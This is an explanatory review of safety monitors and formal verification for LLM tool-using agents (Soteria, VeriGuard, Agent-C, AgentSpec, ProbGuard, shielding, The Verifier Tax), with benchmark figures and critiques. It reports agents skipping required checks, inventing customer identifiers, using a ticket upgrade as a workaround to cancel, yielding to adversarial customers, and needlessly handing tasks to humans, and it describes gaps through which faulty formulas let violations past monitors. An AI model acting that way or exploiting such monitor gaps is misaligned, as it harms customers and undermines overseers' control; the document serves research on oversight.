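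Longer tasks combine several procedures, such as a cancellation and a refund. He and colleagues let the model build its plan from *sub-plans*, procedures that Soteria has already verified. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and the main plan can call it like a tool, so the verifier doesn't have to check its steps again. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

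If verification still fails after the last retry, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan. Soteria warns the model which rules it could not prove the plan follows, and a monitor checks every call against all the rules and blocks any call that would break a rule.

### How Soteria performed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 tasks from a retail benchmark in the same family, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and command lines. They compared it with four alternatives. The first was the plain-language rulebook alone. The second, NeMo Guardrails, used a language model to judge each call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, checked calls against formal rules.

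*Conformance* is the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of the formal rules. The *safe success rate*, which Dantas and colleagues treat as the main measure of how well enforcement works, is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation. Conformance was 100% for Soteria with every model on every benchmark, and at most 93% for the alternatives. The table gives safe success rates for the best alternative and for Soteria:

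| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a safe success rate of 52% with no safeguard, 56% with AgentSpec and 88% with Soteria. On the retail tasks, much of the gain came from Opus attempting required changes more often, which had little to do with safety. Without a safeguard, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It attempted the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. With a plan that stated which change to make and when, it always attempted the change.

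The Toolathlon results are much weaker. Opus completed 8 of the 43 tasks safely with Soteria and 5 with no safeguard, a difference that could easily be chance. If we also count tasks where it broke a rule, Opus completed 13 with no safeguard, so Soteria made it less useful on these tasks. An agent can also follow the rules without being useful. With AgentSpec, GPT-5.4-mini broke no rule in 93% of the Toolathlon tasks but completed none of them safely.

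Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries to save money. Soteria's average safe success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. Soteria's large advantage in safe success may therefore depend on the model and the number of planning retries allowed.

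Soteria also makes a new plan each time the customer replies, which adds to the cost. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper on them, at 43 cents compared with 97.

### What the proof contributed

To separate the effects of Soteria's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time. These are the airline results for GPT-5.4-mini:

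| Version | Conformance | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 44% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% |

Verification raised conformance by six percentage points (three of 50 tasks) and safe success by one task. Conformance reached 100% only with the monitor. The experiment didn't include a version with the monitor but without verification, so it can't show how much the proofs add once a monitor is in place. An unverified plan helped somewhat, since the same model's safe success rate was lower, at 34%, with the rulebook alone.

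Any working monitor would score 100%, however bad the model is, because the monitor blocks any call that would break one of the formulas and the score counts the calls that broke one of those same formulas. The score measures compliance only with these formulas, which a language model drafted and He and colleagues then checked, corrected and added to by hand.

Two of the 98 formulas across the three benchmarks, both read-back rules for files, are exceptions. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot fully enforce them. The proof has a clearer role here because the verifier can check that every path to a successful end includes the read. Soteria also checks at the end of the task whether any required call is missing.

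### Verifying a gatekeeper or a workflow

A developer can verify the function that checks an agent's actions, which avoids the need for a new proof for every plan. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model writes a short Python function that allows or denies an action, along with preconditions and postconditions for that function. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and has a verifier called Nagini try to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model tries again. The finished function then checks each of the agent's actions.

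The function needs clean inputs, but an agent's output may be free text, so another language model extracts the arguments. The proof doesn't cover this step. An example in the prompt used by Miculicich and colleagues includes a request to email two people, but gives an address for only one of them. The other is identified only by name, "Dona Jhonson". The expected output lists her address as "dona@example.com", which appears nowhere in the text. A function that checks for company addresses could be proved correct and still approve an email based on a guessed address.

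VeriGuard reduced the share of successful attacks to 0% with four different models on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools. But a language model that only judged each action against the same request also reached 0%. When VeriGuard's components were added one by one, the share fell to zero before the proof step was added.

Under attack, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.3% of its ordinary tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the language-model judge. This advantage may come from replanning, since VeriGuard stops a tool call that violates the policy and then has the agent plan again. When VeriGuard only blocked the action, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks.

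On another benchmark, where some users are forbidden to perform certain actions on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were in fact allowed. A proved function can make such mistakes if its inputs are wrong or if its conditions misstate the rule. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to confirm that the conditions match what the user meant.

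Some agents follow a *workflow graph*, in which a developer has fixed the possible steps, instead of writing their own plans. The language model may choose between branches but can't add new ones. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs from four common programming frameworks and checks them before the agent runs. In one example, an email assistant sorts messages into urgent and normal, but the developer forgot to connect the draft of a normal reply to the step that sends it. The checker finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

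Agentproof also accepts rules about the order of events. It turns each rule into a small automaton and checks every combination of a position in the graph and a state of the automaton. The search covers every path in the graph, so a pass is reliable as far as the graph is accurate. An alarm may be false, because the agent would never take some of those paths. In a comparison with random runs, the search found a missing human review that the runs had not exposed.

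The structural checks take only about 105 milliseconds for a graph of 5,000 nodes, but the workflows in the study had just 5 to 12 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 5 had structural defects and 10 had no step for human approval. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows and deliberately included defects, so the counts show what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are.

Agentproof can't express the flown-flight rule, for two reasons. Its rules refer to the names of tools but not to their arguments, so they can't require that the check and the cancellation concern the same reservation. They also can't refer to the past. As a result, one published example, meant to ensure that somebody approves each software deployment, requires an approval *after* the deployment. By the published definition, the formula fails only if a second deployment comes before that approval, so an agent that deploys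 once and never gets approval would pass.

### From a verified plan to a safe run

He and colleagues claim a hard guarantee of conformance, but Dantas and colleagues found no system in their review that gives formal guarantees for whole tasks. Much of this difference comes from the assumptions needed in addition to the proof. A verified plan leads to a safe run only if the agent follows the plan, the tool contracts are accurate, and the rules cover everything that matters.

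Agents often do not follow their plans. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs in which a programming agent tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and then validate the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test, especially for easy bugs. Devstral-small followed the standard order, but it still tended to write the test first when the researchers told it to patch first. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder benchmark that was less likely to be in the models' training data. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

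These were fairly small or old models, and people had written their plans. But an agent can also abandon a plan it wrote itself. In Soteria's tests without the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks. Nearly all its plans passed verification in the comparison of sub-plans, so most of those violations probably happened because the model departed from a good plan.

Software sometimes reveals that an agent has skipped a step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that on websites, leaving out a necessary step can make later actions fail. The airline's software, however, processes a cancellation whether or not the agent has checked the flights, so skipping the check causes no such failure.

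A developer can force the agent to follow the plan by using Soteria's strict mode, which permits only the calls the plan allows at the current state. Only fully verified plans can run in this mode. If the model tries to cancel at the point where the plan requires No-Flown, Soteria blocks the call and lists the permitted ones. But strict mode also blocks harmless calls. A customer who wants to cancel RES123 may also ask about RES456, and the agent can't look up RES456 unless the plan includes that lookup.

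The main tests used a looser mode, in which the plan is only a guide and the monitor checks every call. For a rule such as the flown-flight rule, safety then no longer depends on whether the agent follows the plan, or even on whether the plan passed verification. The proof mainly helps the agent finish the task, because it shows that there is a route the monitor will not block. (How blocking affects training and task success is a separate question.)

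Both the proof and the monitor rely on what the tools return. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they disagree, for example if Cancel-Resv returns a reservation that is still active. This catches only errors that are visible in the result, so a wrong "true" from No-Flown would go undetected. A true contract can also become false when somebody changes the software.

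A plan may also leave some decisions to the language model. In one example from He and colleagues, the model chooses flights for a booking. The proof assumes that there is at least one flight and that each has enough seats, and Soteria checks both assumptions when the plan runs. These conditions don't ensure that the model chooses the flight the customer wanted.

The rules can be incomplete even when the tools are reliable. He and colleagues formalised only the rules about actions that change the database and leave evidence in the trace, so a false statement to a customer breaks none of the formulas. Some formulas, as published, are also looser than the rulebook. The rulebook allows a cancellation if insurance covers the customer's reason, but the formula accepts any insured ticket. The rulebook sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but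 the formula allows either amount in both cases. Careful translation could fix both formulas.

A rule is harder to formalize when people disagree about what it means. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether the customer had already flown part of it. He et al. count the missing check as a violation and call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. But none of their 24 published formulas forbids the upgrade. An agent that ran the check, upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again and cancelled it would satisfy all of them. The benchmark gave the original run full marks for its final database, so its designers may have considered the upgrade legitimate.

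## Blocking forbidden actions during training and use

Soteria's monitor guards a model that has finished training, but a developer can also run a monitor while an agent is still learning. Learning agents find out what actions do by trying them, and a Lagrange multiplier rises only after violations. If the airline agent trained on the live booking system, each of those violations could leave a customer without a ticket.

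In *shielding*, a monitor between the policy and its environment checks each action the policy proposes and removes or replaces any that a rule forbids. The constraint can then hold from the first training run, including during exploration, and after training ends.

### Zero violations in simulated tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, introduced shielding for rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An algorithm builds the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield works with very different learning algorithms because it needs no access to their inner workings. In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is the need for someone to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

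*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended this to agents that learn from images. An object detector finds the positions of dangerous objects, and a monitor derived from a machine-checked proof classifies each action as safe or unsafe. If the policy picks an unsafe action, the system draws a safe one at random and carries that out instead. The paper compares the shielded agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks:

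| Task | Violations in training, PPO | Violations in training, shielded | Reward, PPO | Reward, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X's and avoid O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the clean-up task, the reward encourages violations. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, which the agent gets more reward for cleaning up. A shield blocks the collision regardless of the reward.

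The zeros depend on four assumptions. The detector's error must stay below a known bound. The agent must start in a safe state, and every state it reaches through safe actions must offer another safe action. The model of how objects move must be correct, and so must the model of what a safe controller may do. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the agent never leaves the safe states during training, and that a learning algorithm that would find the best policy without the shield will find the best safe policy with the shield.

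Most of this is easier for the airline agent. The log records its calls exactly, so there is no need to rely on a detector. A permitted action is always available, because the agent can ask a question or hand the customer to a human. The flown-flight formula already identifies the forbidden cancellations without a model of what happens next.

### What the policy learns behind a shield

Suppose a customer has just asked to cancel RES123. The policy gives probability 0.6 to cancelling at once, which the rule forbids, 0.3 to running the No-Flown check and 0.1 to asking a question. *Masking* sets the forbidden probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.4:

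$$(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)\ \longrightarrow\ (0,\ 0.75,\ 0.25)$$

The agent now behaves well, but the policy has not learned to avoid the cancellation. The network computes a score $z$ for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to $e^z$. With the mask on, the probability of the check is

$$p'(\text{check})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{check}}}}{e^{z_{\text{check}}}+e^{z_{\text{ask}}}}$$

The cancellation's score does not appear in this formula, so its gradient is zero. If the check turns out well, training raises $z_{\text{check}}$ and lowers $z_{\text{ask}}$, with gradients of $0.25$ and $-0.25$. Without the mask, training would also lower $z_{\text{cancel}}$, with a gradient of $-0.6$.

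Suppose training continues this way, with equal and opposite changes to the two permitted scores, until the masked policy runs the check 90% of the time. If somebody then removes the monitor, the policy cancels without a check 51% of the time, runs the check 44% of the time and asks a question 5% of the time. In a real network the actions share weights, so training on the permitted ones can also raise or lower the cancellation's score, but no part of the training signal is designed to lower it.

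Masking also requires the monitor to judge every option before the policy chooses. That works for three options, but a language model writes its calls as free text, so the monitor can't list and mask them all. The monitor can instead reject a forbidden call and let the model draw another. Drawing independently until a call passes gives the two allowed options the same probabilities as masking, 0.75 and 0.25, after 2.5 draws on average. But a model that always picks its most probable output will propose the same cancellation every time, so the monitor has to exclude the rejected call or return a reason for the refusal.

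If the shield instead replaces the cancellation with one of the two permitted actions at random, the agent runs the check 60% of the time and asks a question 40% of the time. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration*, the shield wraps the environment, so the learning algorithm credits the result to the action that the policy proposed. If checks and questions lead to equally good results, the forbidden cancellation gets the same credit as either, and training does not discourage the policy from proposing it. If a check earns a reward of 1 and a question earns 0, the cancellation earns 0.5 on average, and training gradually shifts the policy toward the check. Random replacement would also be a poor choice for the airline agent because a random permitted call could change a booking in ways the customer never asked for.

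The developer can also block the call and subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a blocked cancellation earns −1, a check 1 and a question 0. The average reward is −0.3, so the cancellation is 0.7 below average and training makes it less likely. *Verifiably Safe Exploration* warns that penalties are brittle when they are the only protection, since a small penalty may not outweigh the reward from a shortcut. The size matters less behind a monitor, because forbidden calls never reach the database even if the penalty is too small to stop the policy from proposing them. However, too large a penalty may teach the agent to avoid all cancellations, even proper ones.

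| Method | What happens to the forbidden 60% | Effect of training on the cancellation's score |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Goes to the check and the question, 3 to 1 | No direct effect |
| Random replacement | Goes to the check and the question equally | Depends on how well the replacements turn out |
| Blocking with a penalty | Becomes a refusal, and the agent chooses again | Lowers it |

Blocking with a penalty also fits the constrained problem. If each blocked attempt counts as a cost of 1, a Lagrange multiplier can set the penalty, and developers can measure how often the policy would break the rule without letting it do so. Counting blocked attempts is also useful after training, because a test with the monitor on certifies the policy and the monitor together, and the count shows how much of the safety comes from the monitor.

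### Rules that fire before a tool call

The recent systems AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard put shields around language-model agents. They act only while the agent is in use and don't change the model's weights, so they don't test what a policy learns when it is trained with a shield.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules with three parts. The *trigger* is an event, such as a bank transfer. The *check* is a list of conditions, such as that the recipient is not a family member. The *enforcement* is what happens if all the conditions hold. It can stop the agent, ask the user to inspect the action, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider in light of the violation. For the flown-flight rule, the trigger would be a call to Cancel-Resv, the check that no earlier No-Flown call returned "true" for the same reservation, and the enforcement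 to stop the agent.

AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary program functions that receive the user's request and the agent's history, so they can check earlier calls. AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. This adds milliseconds of delay.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent wrote programs for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the headline claim of over 90%. Most of the remaining misses were programs with a side-channel weakness, where the rules flagged only 3 out of 25. People judged 58 of the flagged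 programs harmless and let them run.

The rules were written from descriptions of the same risks they were tested on, so the result is little evidence of how well they would handle risks that nobody anticipated. In a separate test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

With AgentSpec, a household robot agent completed no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories. Without it, the agent had carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the category. AgentSpec also slightly reduced the completion of safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

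### Predicting a violation

A rule that triggers just before a violation may act too late to prevent it. If a household agent must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes, blocking its next action at minute ten does not bring it back to the kitchen. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to intervene earlier by estimating whether a run is heading toward a violation.

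A domain expert first picks the facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts the transitions between states in recorded runs. In one of its examples, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of about 17%. It adds one to the count for each possible pair of states, so that a rare transition doesn't get a probability of zero just because the recordings missed it. The result is a Markov chain, from which a standard program computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state.

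When this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard intervenes. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the agent's plan to leave the kitchen with the stove on lowers the estimated probability to 0.86. ProbGuard then adds a warning to the model's prompt with the rule, the current state and the reason for the prediction. The model can still take the action despite the warning.

In the household tests, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as the unmonitored agent. A stricter version that halts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. In tests with driving software that uses no language model, ProbGuard issued warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds ahead with stricter thresholds.

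A theorem bounds the error of ProbGuard's predictions, but the driving tests do not meet the theorem's conditions. The number of recordings it requires grows with the square of a quantity that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities affect the long-run prediction. For driving, this quantity is between 10 million and 100 million, which multiplies the requirement by at least $10^{14}$. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recordings per scenario and say they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not certifying the model. The chain also describes how the agent behaves without warnings, so it cannot give the probability that a warned agent will stay safe.

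Predicting violations would add little to a rule against cancelling flights that have already been flown, since a monitor can block the cancellation when the agent attempts it. Prediction makes more sense for rules that an agent can break by doing nothing, such as a limit on how long a customer may wait.

### Checking a call with a solver

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each tool call as the model generates it. Its rule language has terms such as Before, After, Forall and Exists. The flown-flight rule would take roughly this form:

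$$\text{Before}\bigl(\text{Cancel-Resv}(r),\ \text{True},\ \text{No-Flown}(r'),\ r'=r\wedge \text{output}=\text{true}\bigr)$$

"True" in the second position means the rule covers every cancellation. Rules can also refer to the database through functions that the tool developers supply. For example, one rule for an online shop requires that a refund go to the original payment method or a gift card.

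Agent-C translates the rules and the trace so far into logic. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an automated solver to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If the model tries to cancel RES123 with no earlier check, Agent-C blocks the call because no later call can supply the missing earlier check.

Agent-C never carries out a rejected call. If the developer can read the model's probabilities for each next word fragment, Agent-C deletes the call and has the model generate another from that point, with a penalty on repeating the same one. Commercial models do not expose all these probabilities, so for them Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. If it runs out of retries, it records an error message that the model can read at the next step.

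Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call. If another clerk updates a record in that time, the guarantee no longer applies.

They tested Agent-C on the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks of *$\tau$-bench*. No run broke a rule. The table gives safe success rates without a safeguard and with Agent-C:

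| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% → 42.1% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% → 52.8% | 14.7% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

Kamath and colleagues call safe success "utility", which is easy to mistake for ordinary task success. An unguarded Qwen3-8B broke a rule in about three quarters of its retail runs, and none of those runs could count as a safe success, even if the customer got what they wanted. Safe success rose, but the figures do not show whether the agents completed more tasks overall. The gain was small for the stronger models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less than one task in 50 on the airline tasks.

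The same experiments tested AgentSpec with the Qwen3 models. Although Kamath and colleagues had written rules for it from the same policy documents, it prevented violations in only 65% to 86% of the ordinary runs, depending on the model and domain. This may be partly because AgentSpec's language, as they describe it, cannot express conditions on the tools' data. Its safe success rate with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks was still slightly higher than Agent-C's, at 38.7% compared with 35.8%.

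The evaluation also included 17 tasks for each domain in which the simulated customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. An unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in 5 of the 17 retail cases (29%). With Agent-C, none of these attacks succeeded.

The solver and the retries take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a safeguard.

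### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that blocking may not help. It also used *$\tau$-bench*, with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model attempted all 165 tasks three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs.

In the first set-up, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model acted in turn as a planner that chose the next step, an actor that wrote the tool call, and a verifier that approved or rejected it. The third set-up also gave the verifier the domain's safety rules. A separate audit program then searched the traces for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented identifiers.

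| Model and domain | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier without the rules | Safe success, verifier with the rules | All successes, no verifier → verifier with the rules | Tokens, verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% → 21.5% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 28.7% → 25.3% | 2.2 times |
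| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.0 times |

Safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes). Sah and colleagues call this overhead the "verifier tax", but it includes tokens used by the planner, which was never tested without a verifier.

They also report that the verifier stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. The abstract describes the figure this way, but the introduction and conclusion call it a share of episodes, meaning whole runs. The results section supports the abstract. It gives 94.1%, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, as the chance that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal before it is executed. The figure could hardly be a share of all runs, since the verifier intervened in at most 188 of this model's 345 runs in each retail set-up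 that had one.

A verifier stopped 94% of forbidden actions, but almost no runs succeeded safely. Blocking cannot be the cause, because safe success was just as low or lower without a verifier. Sah and colleagues nevertheless attribute the low rate to agents failing to recover after a refusal, and Dantas and colleagues attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes. Runs in which the verifier rejected something, with no other errors, succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejection or error. Harder tasks may account for some of this small difference. Success fell to 7.7% only when a run had both a rejection and a tool error.

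A better explanation is that the verifier and the audit applied different rules. Invented identifiers accounted for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures on retail tasks. In one run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The software accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The audit counts such a lookup as a violation, but the verifier was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity, because the agent can't identify anyone without one. These runs would therefore have failed the audit even if the verifier had followed its instructions perfectly.

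The verifier worked in some cases. One airline customer claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The record showed the booking was more than 24 hours old, but the agent tried to refund it anyway. The verifier rejected the refund, and the agent explained the policy and passed the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome.

The experiment does not test strict enforcement, because the verifier was a language model that could miss violations, and because the system carried out the last proposal anyway if the verifier rejected three in one turn. The second weakness affected only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier. When Sah and colleagues reanalysed the data as if those runs had stopped and failed, the number of successes fell by only one.

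### Why Agent-C did better

Model size does not explain the difference between the two studies, since Qwen3-8B is slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B yet reached a safe success rate of about 40% with Agent-C. The ability to delete and regenerate part of a call also explains little of the difference. When Kamath and colleagues turned this off and resent the whole prompt after each rejection, Qwen3-8B still succeeded safely in 36.5% of retail tasks, compared with 42.1% with regeneration and 11.3% without a safeguard.

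Part of the gap existed before any monitor intervened. Without a safeguard, Qwen3-8B completed 11% to 12% of tasks safely, compared with 0% to 2.6% for the models in *The Verifier Tax*. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which may have been harder for the agents to work with. The two studies also scored safety differently.

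The most important difference is probably that Agent-C enforces the same formal rules that determine its score, and it enforces them exactly. For example, one rule lets the agent read an order only after an identity lookup by email has returned that order's owner, so the agent could not use an invented customer to open somebody else's order. The rule does not check where the email address came from, so a lucky guess would satisfy it but would count as a violation in the audit by Sah and colleagues.

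Soteria's monitor, which also enforces formal rules exactly, raised safe success on airline tasks too. The evidence so far suggests that blocking can help agents finish tasks safely if the monitor checks the right rules and the model can try again. But nobody has compared an exact monitor and a language-model verifier on the same models with the same audit. Dantas and colleagues point out that the verifier-tax finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

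To stop agents from using invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose a program that would reject any call with an identifier that does not appear earlier in the session. They have not yet tested it. The airline agent's Get-Resv call, for example, would accept a reservation number only if the customer typed it or an earlier call returned it. The check is simple and needs no language model, but an exact comparison would also block the call if the customer wrote "RES one two three", until they typed the number in the usual form.

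## Turning written rules into formal specifications

A monitor that enforces formal rules exactly is useful only if the rules are right. Most organisations write their rules in prose, as refund policies, laws or security manuals, and somebody has to translate them into formal ones. Even Soteria's hand-checked formulas contained mistakes.

### How a translation can fail

The easiest errors to catch are those that make a formula unreadable to a machine. A language model may leave out a bracket in the flown-flight rule, or refer to a tool called Check-Flown when the airline's tool is called No-Flown. A parser finds the missing bracket, checking against a list of tool names finds the wrong name, and the model can try again.

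A formula can also be readable but mean something else. Suppose the model writes

$$\forall c:\text{Cancel-Resv}.\ \exists c':\text{No-Flown}.\quad c' \prec c\ \wedge\ c'.r=\text{true}$$

This requires a successful check before every cancellation, but omits the condition that both calls concern the same reservation. Take a customer with two trips who has already flown the first half of RES123. The formula permits this trace:

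| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get-Resv("RES123") | reservation details |
| 2 | No-Flown("RES456") | true |
| 3 | Cancel-Resv("RES123", "other") | cancelled |

A monitor with this formula allows the cancellation, and a verifier would correctly prove that the plan satisfies the formula. Tests on well-behaved runs would not reveal the error, because every trace that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies this one. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which changing ">" to "<" produces a formula that a solver still accepts, because the solver establishes what follows from the formula, not whether it matches the text.

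Finally, a rule may be missing from the formal policy, sometimes because the translation omits it. The airline rulebook in *$\tau^2$-Bench* allows only one tool call at a time, but *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) leaves this rule out of the formal policy for its monitor, FORGE. With the monitor on, 34.0% of the turns in which agents called airline tools contained several calls, compared with 34.5% without it. In other cases, the rulebook itself lacks the rule because its writers never thought of the situation, and comparing the formulas with the text cannot reveal the gap.

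### How often models get the meaning wrong

In a systematic review of 38 studies found in May 2026, Dantas and colleagues report that leading language models write temporal-logic formulas that parse more than 90% of the time. The much lower figures for correct meaning come from Planetarium, a planning benchmark. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced valid output 96.1% of the time on that benchmark but scored only 24.8% for correct meaning. The best fine-tuned model scored 34.2%.

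Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the Planetarium result as "Very Low", the bottom of a four-level scale, so the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven of their nine main claims have this rating, and the other two, including the one about parsing, are rated "Moderate". Even these ratings are fairly generous, because Dantas and colleagues start every claim at "High" and mark it down for weaknesses, whereas the standard guidelines start observational studies at "Low".

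The selection of studies is also uncertain because one person did the original screening. When three of the authors repeated the search in September 2026, they mostly agreed on which papers to include, but the search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found ten older papers that the review should have included. All three authors would exclude three of the studies behind the 90% figure because those studies translate sentences into logic without an agent.

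Newer models do much better on short, clear sentences. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 five worked examples and had them translate robot instructions, about nine words long on average, into temporal logic. On average, 86.2% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference answer. Some of the errors arose because the instructions were ambiguous. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not forbid a visit to B before A. When Saha and colleagues removed such cases and clarified a few ambiguous references, accuracy rose to 93.4%. On a second, synthetic set, removing the ambiguous cases raised accuracy from 76.5% to 97.4%.

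These tests use a different formal language from Planetarium's, so they don't measure how much models have improved on planning problems. Small models also still write formulas that are syntactically valid but have the wrong meaning. With the full set of aids in *LTLGuard* (2026), Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% of its formulas were correct.

Real rules are longer and harder to translate. Saha and colleagues also used the two models to translate 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words and often refer to one another. They ran each model at two randomness settings, producing four translations of each text. All four translations had the same meaning for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25.0% of the legal sections.

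The driving code has no reference formulas to compare against, so Saha and colleagues generated one of the shortest violating traces for each final formula and had people judge whether it really broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 formulas (84%). A correct formula must pass this test, as they point out, but the test is weak. The faulty flown-flight formula would pass it, because its shortest violating trace is a cancellation with no check at all, which also breaks the real rule.

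### Finding errors through disagreement

If two translations of a rule differ, a program can look for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. Given the correct flown-flight formula and the faulty one, it would produce a trace in which the agent checks RES456 and cancels RES123. A person can recognise the mistake in that trace without reading either formula.

*NeuroSTAR* automates this search. It turns each candidate formula into an automaton, computes where the automata differ, and has a language model judge the resulting traces against the original text. The translators then revise their formulas. On the robot instructions, excluding ambiguous cases, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.4%.

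The judge can also make mistakes. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) measured this for a related task, in which a judge working partly from plain-language context decides whether one statement follows from another. Of 30 conclusions that the judge accepted, a solver confirmed 22 and refuted one. The solver couldn't settle the other seven because they depended on facts stated only in plain language.

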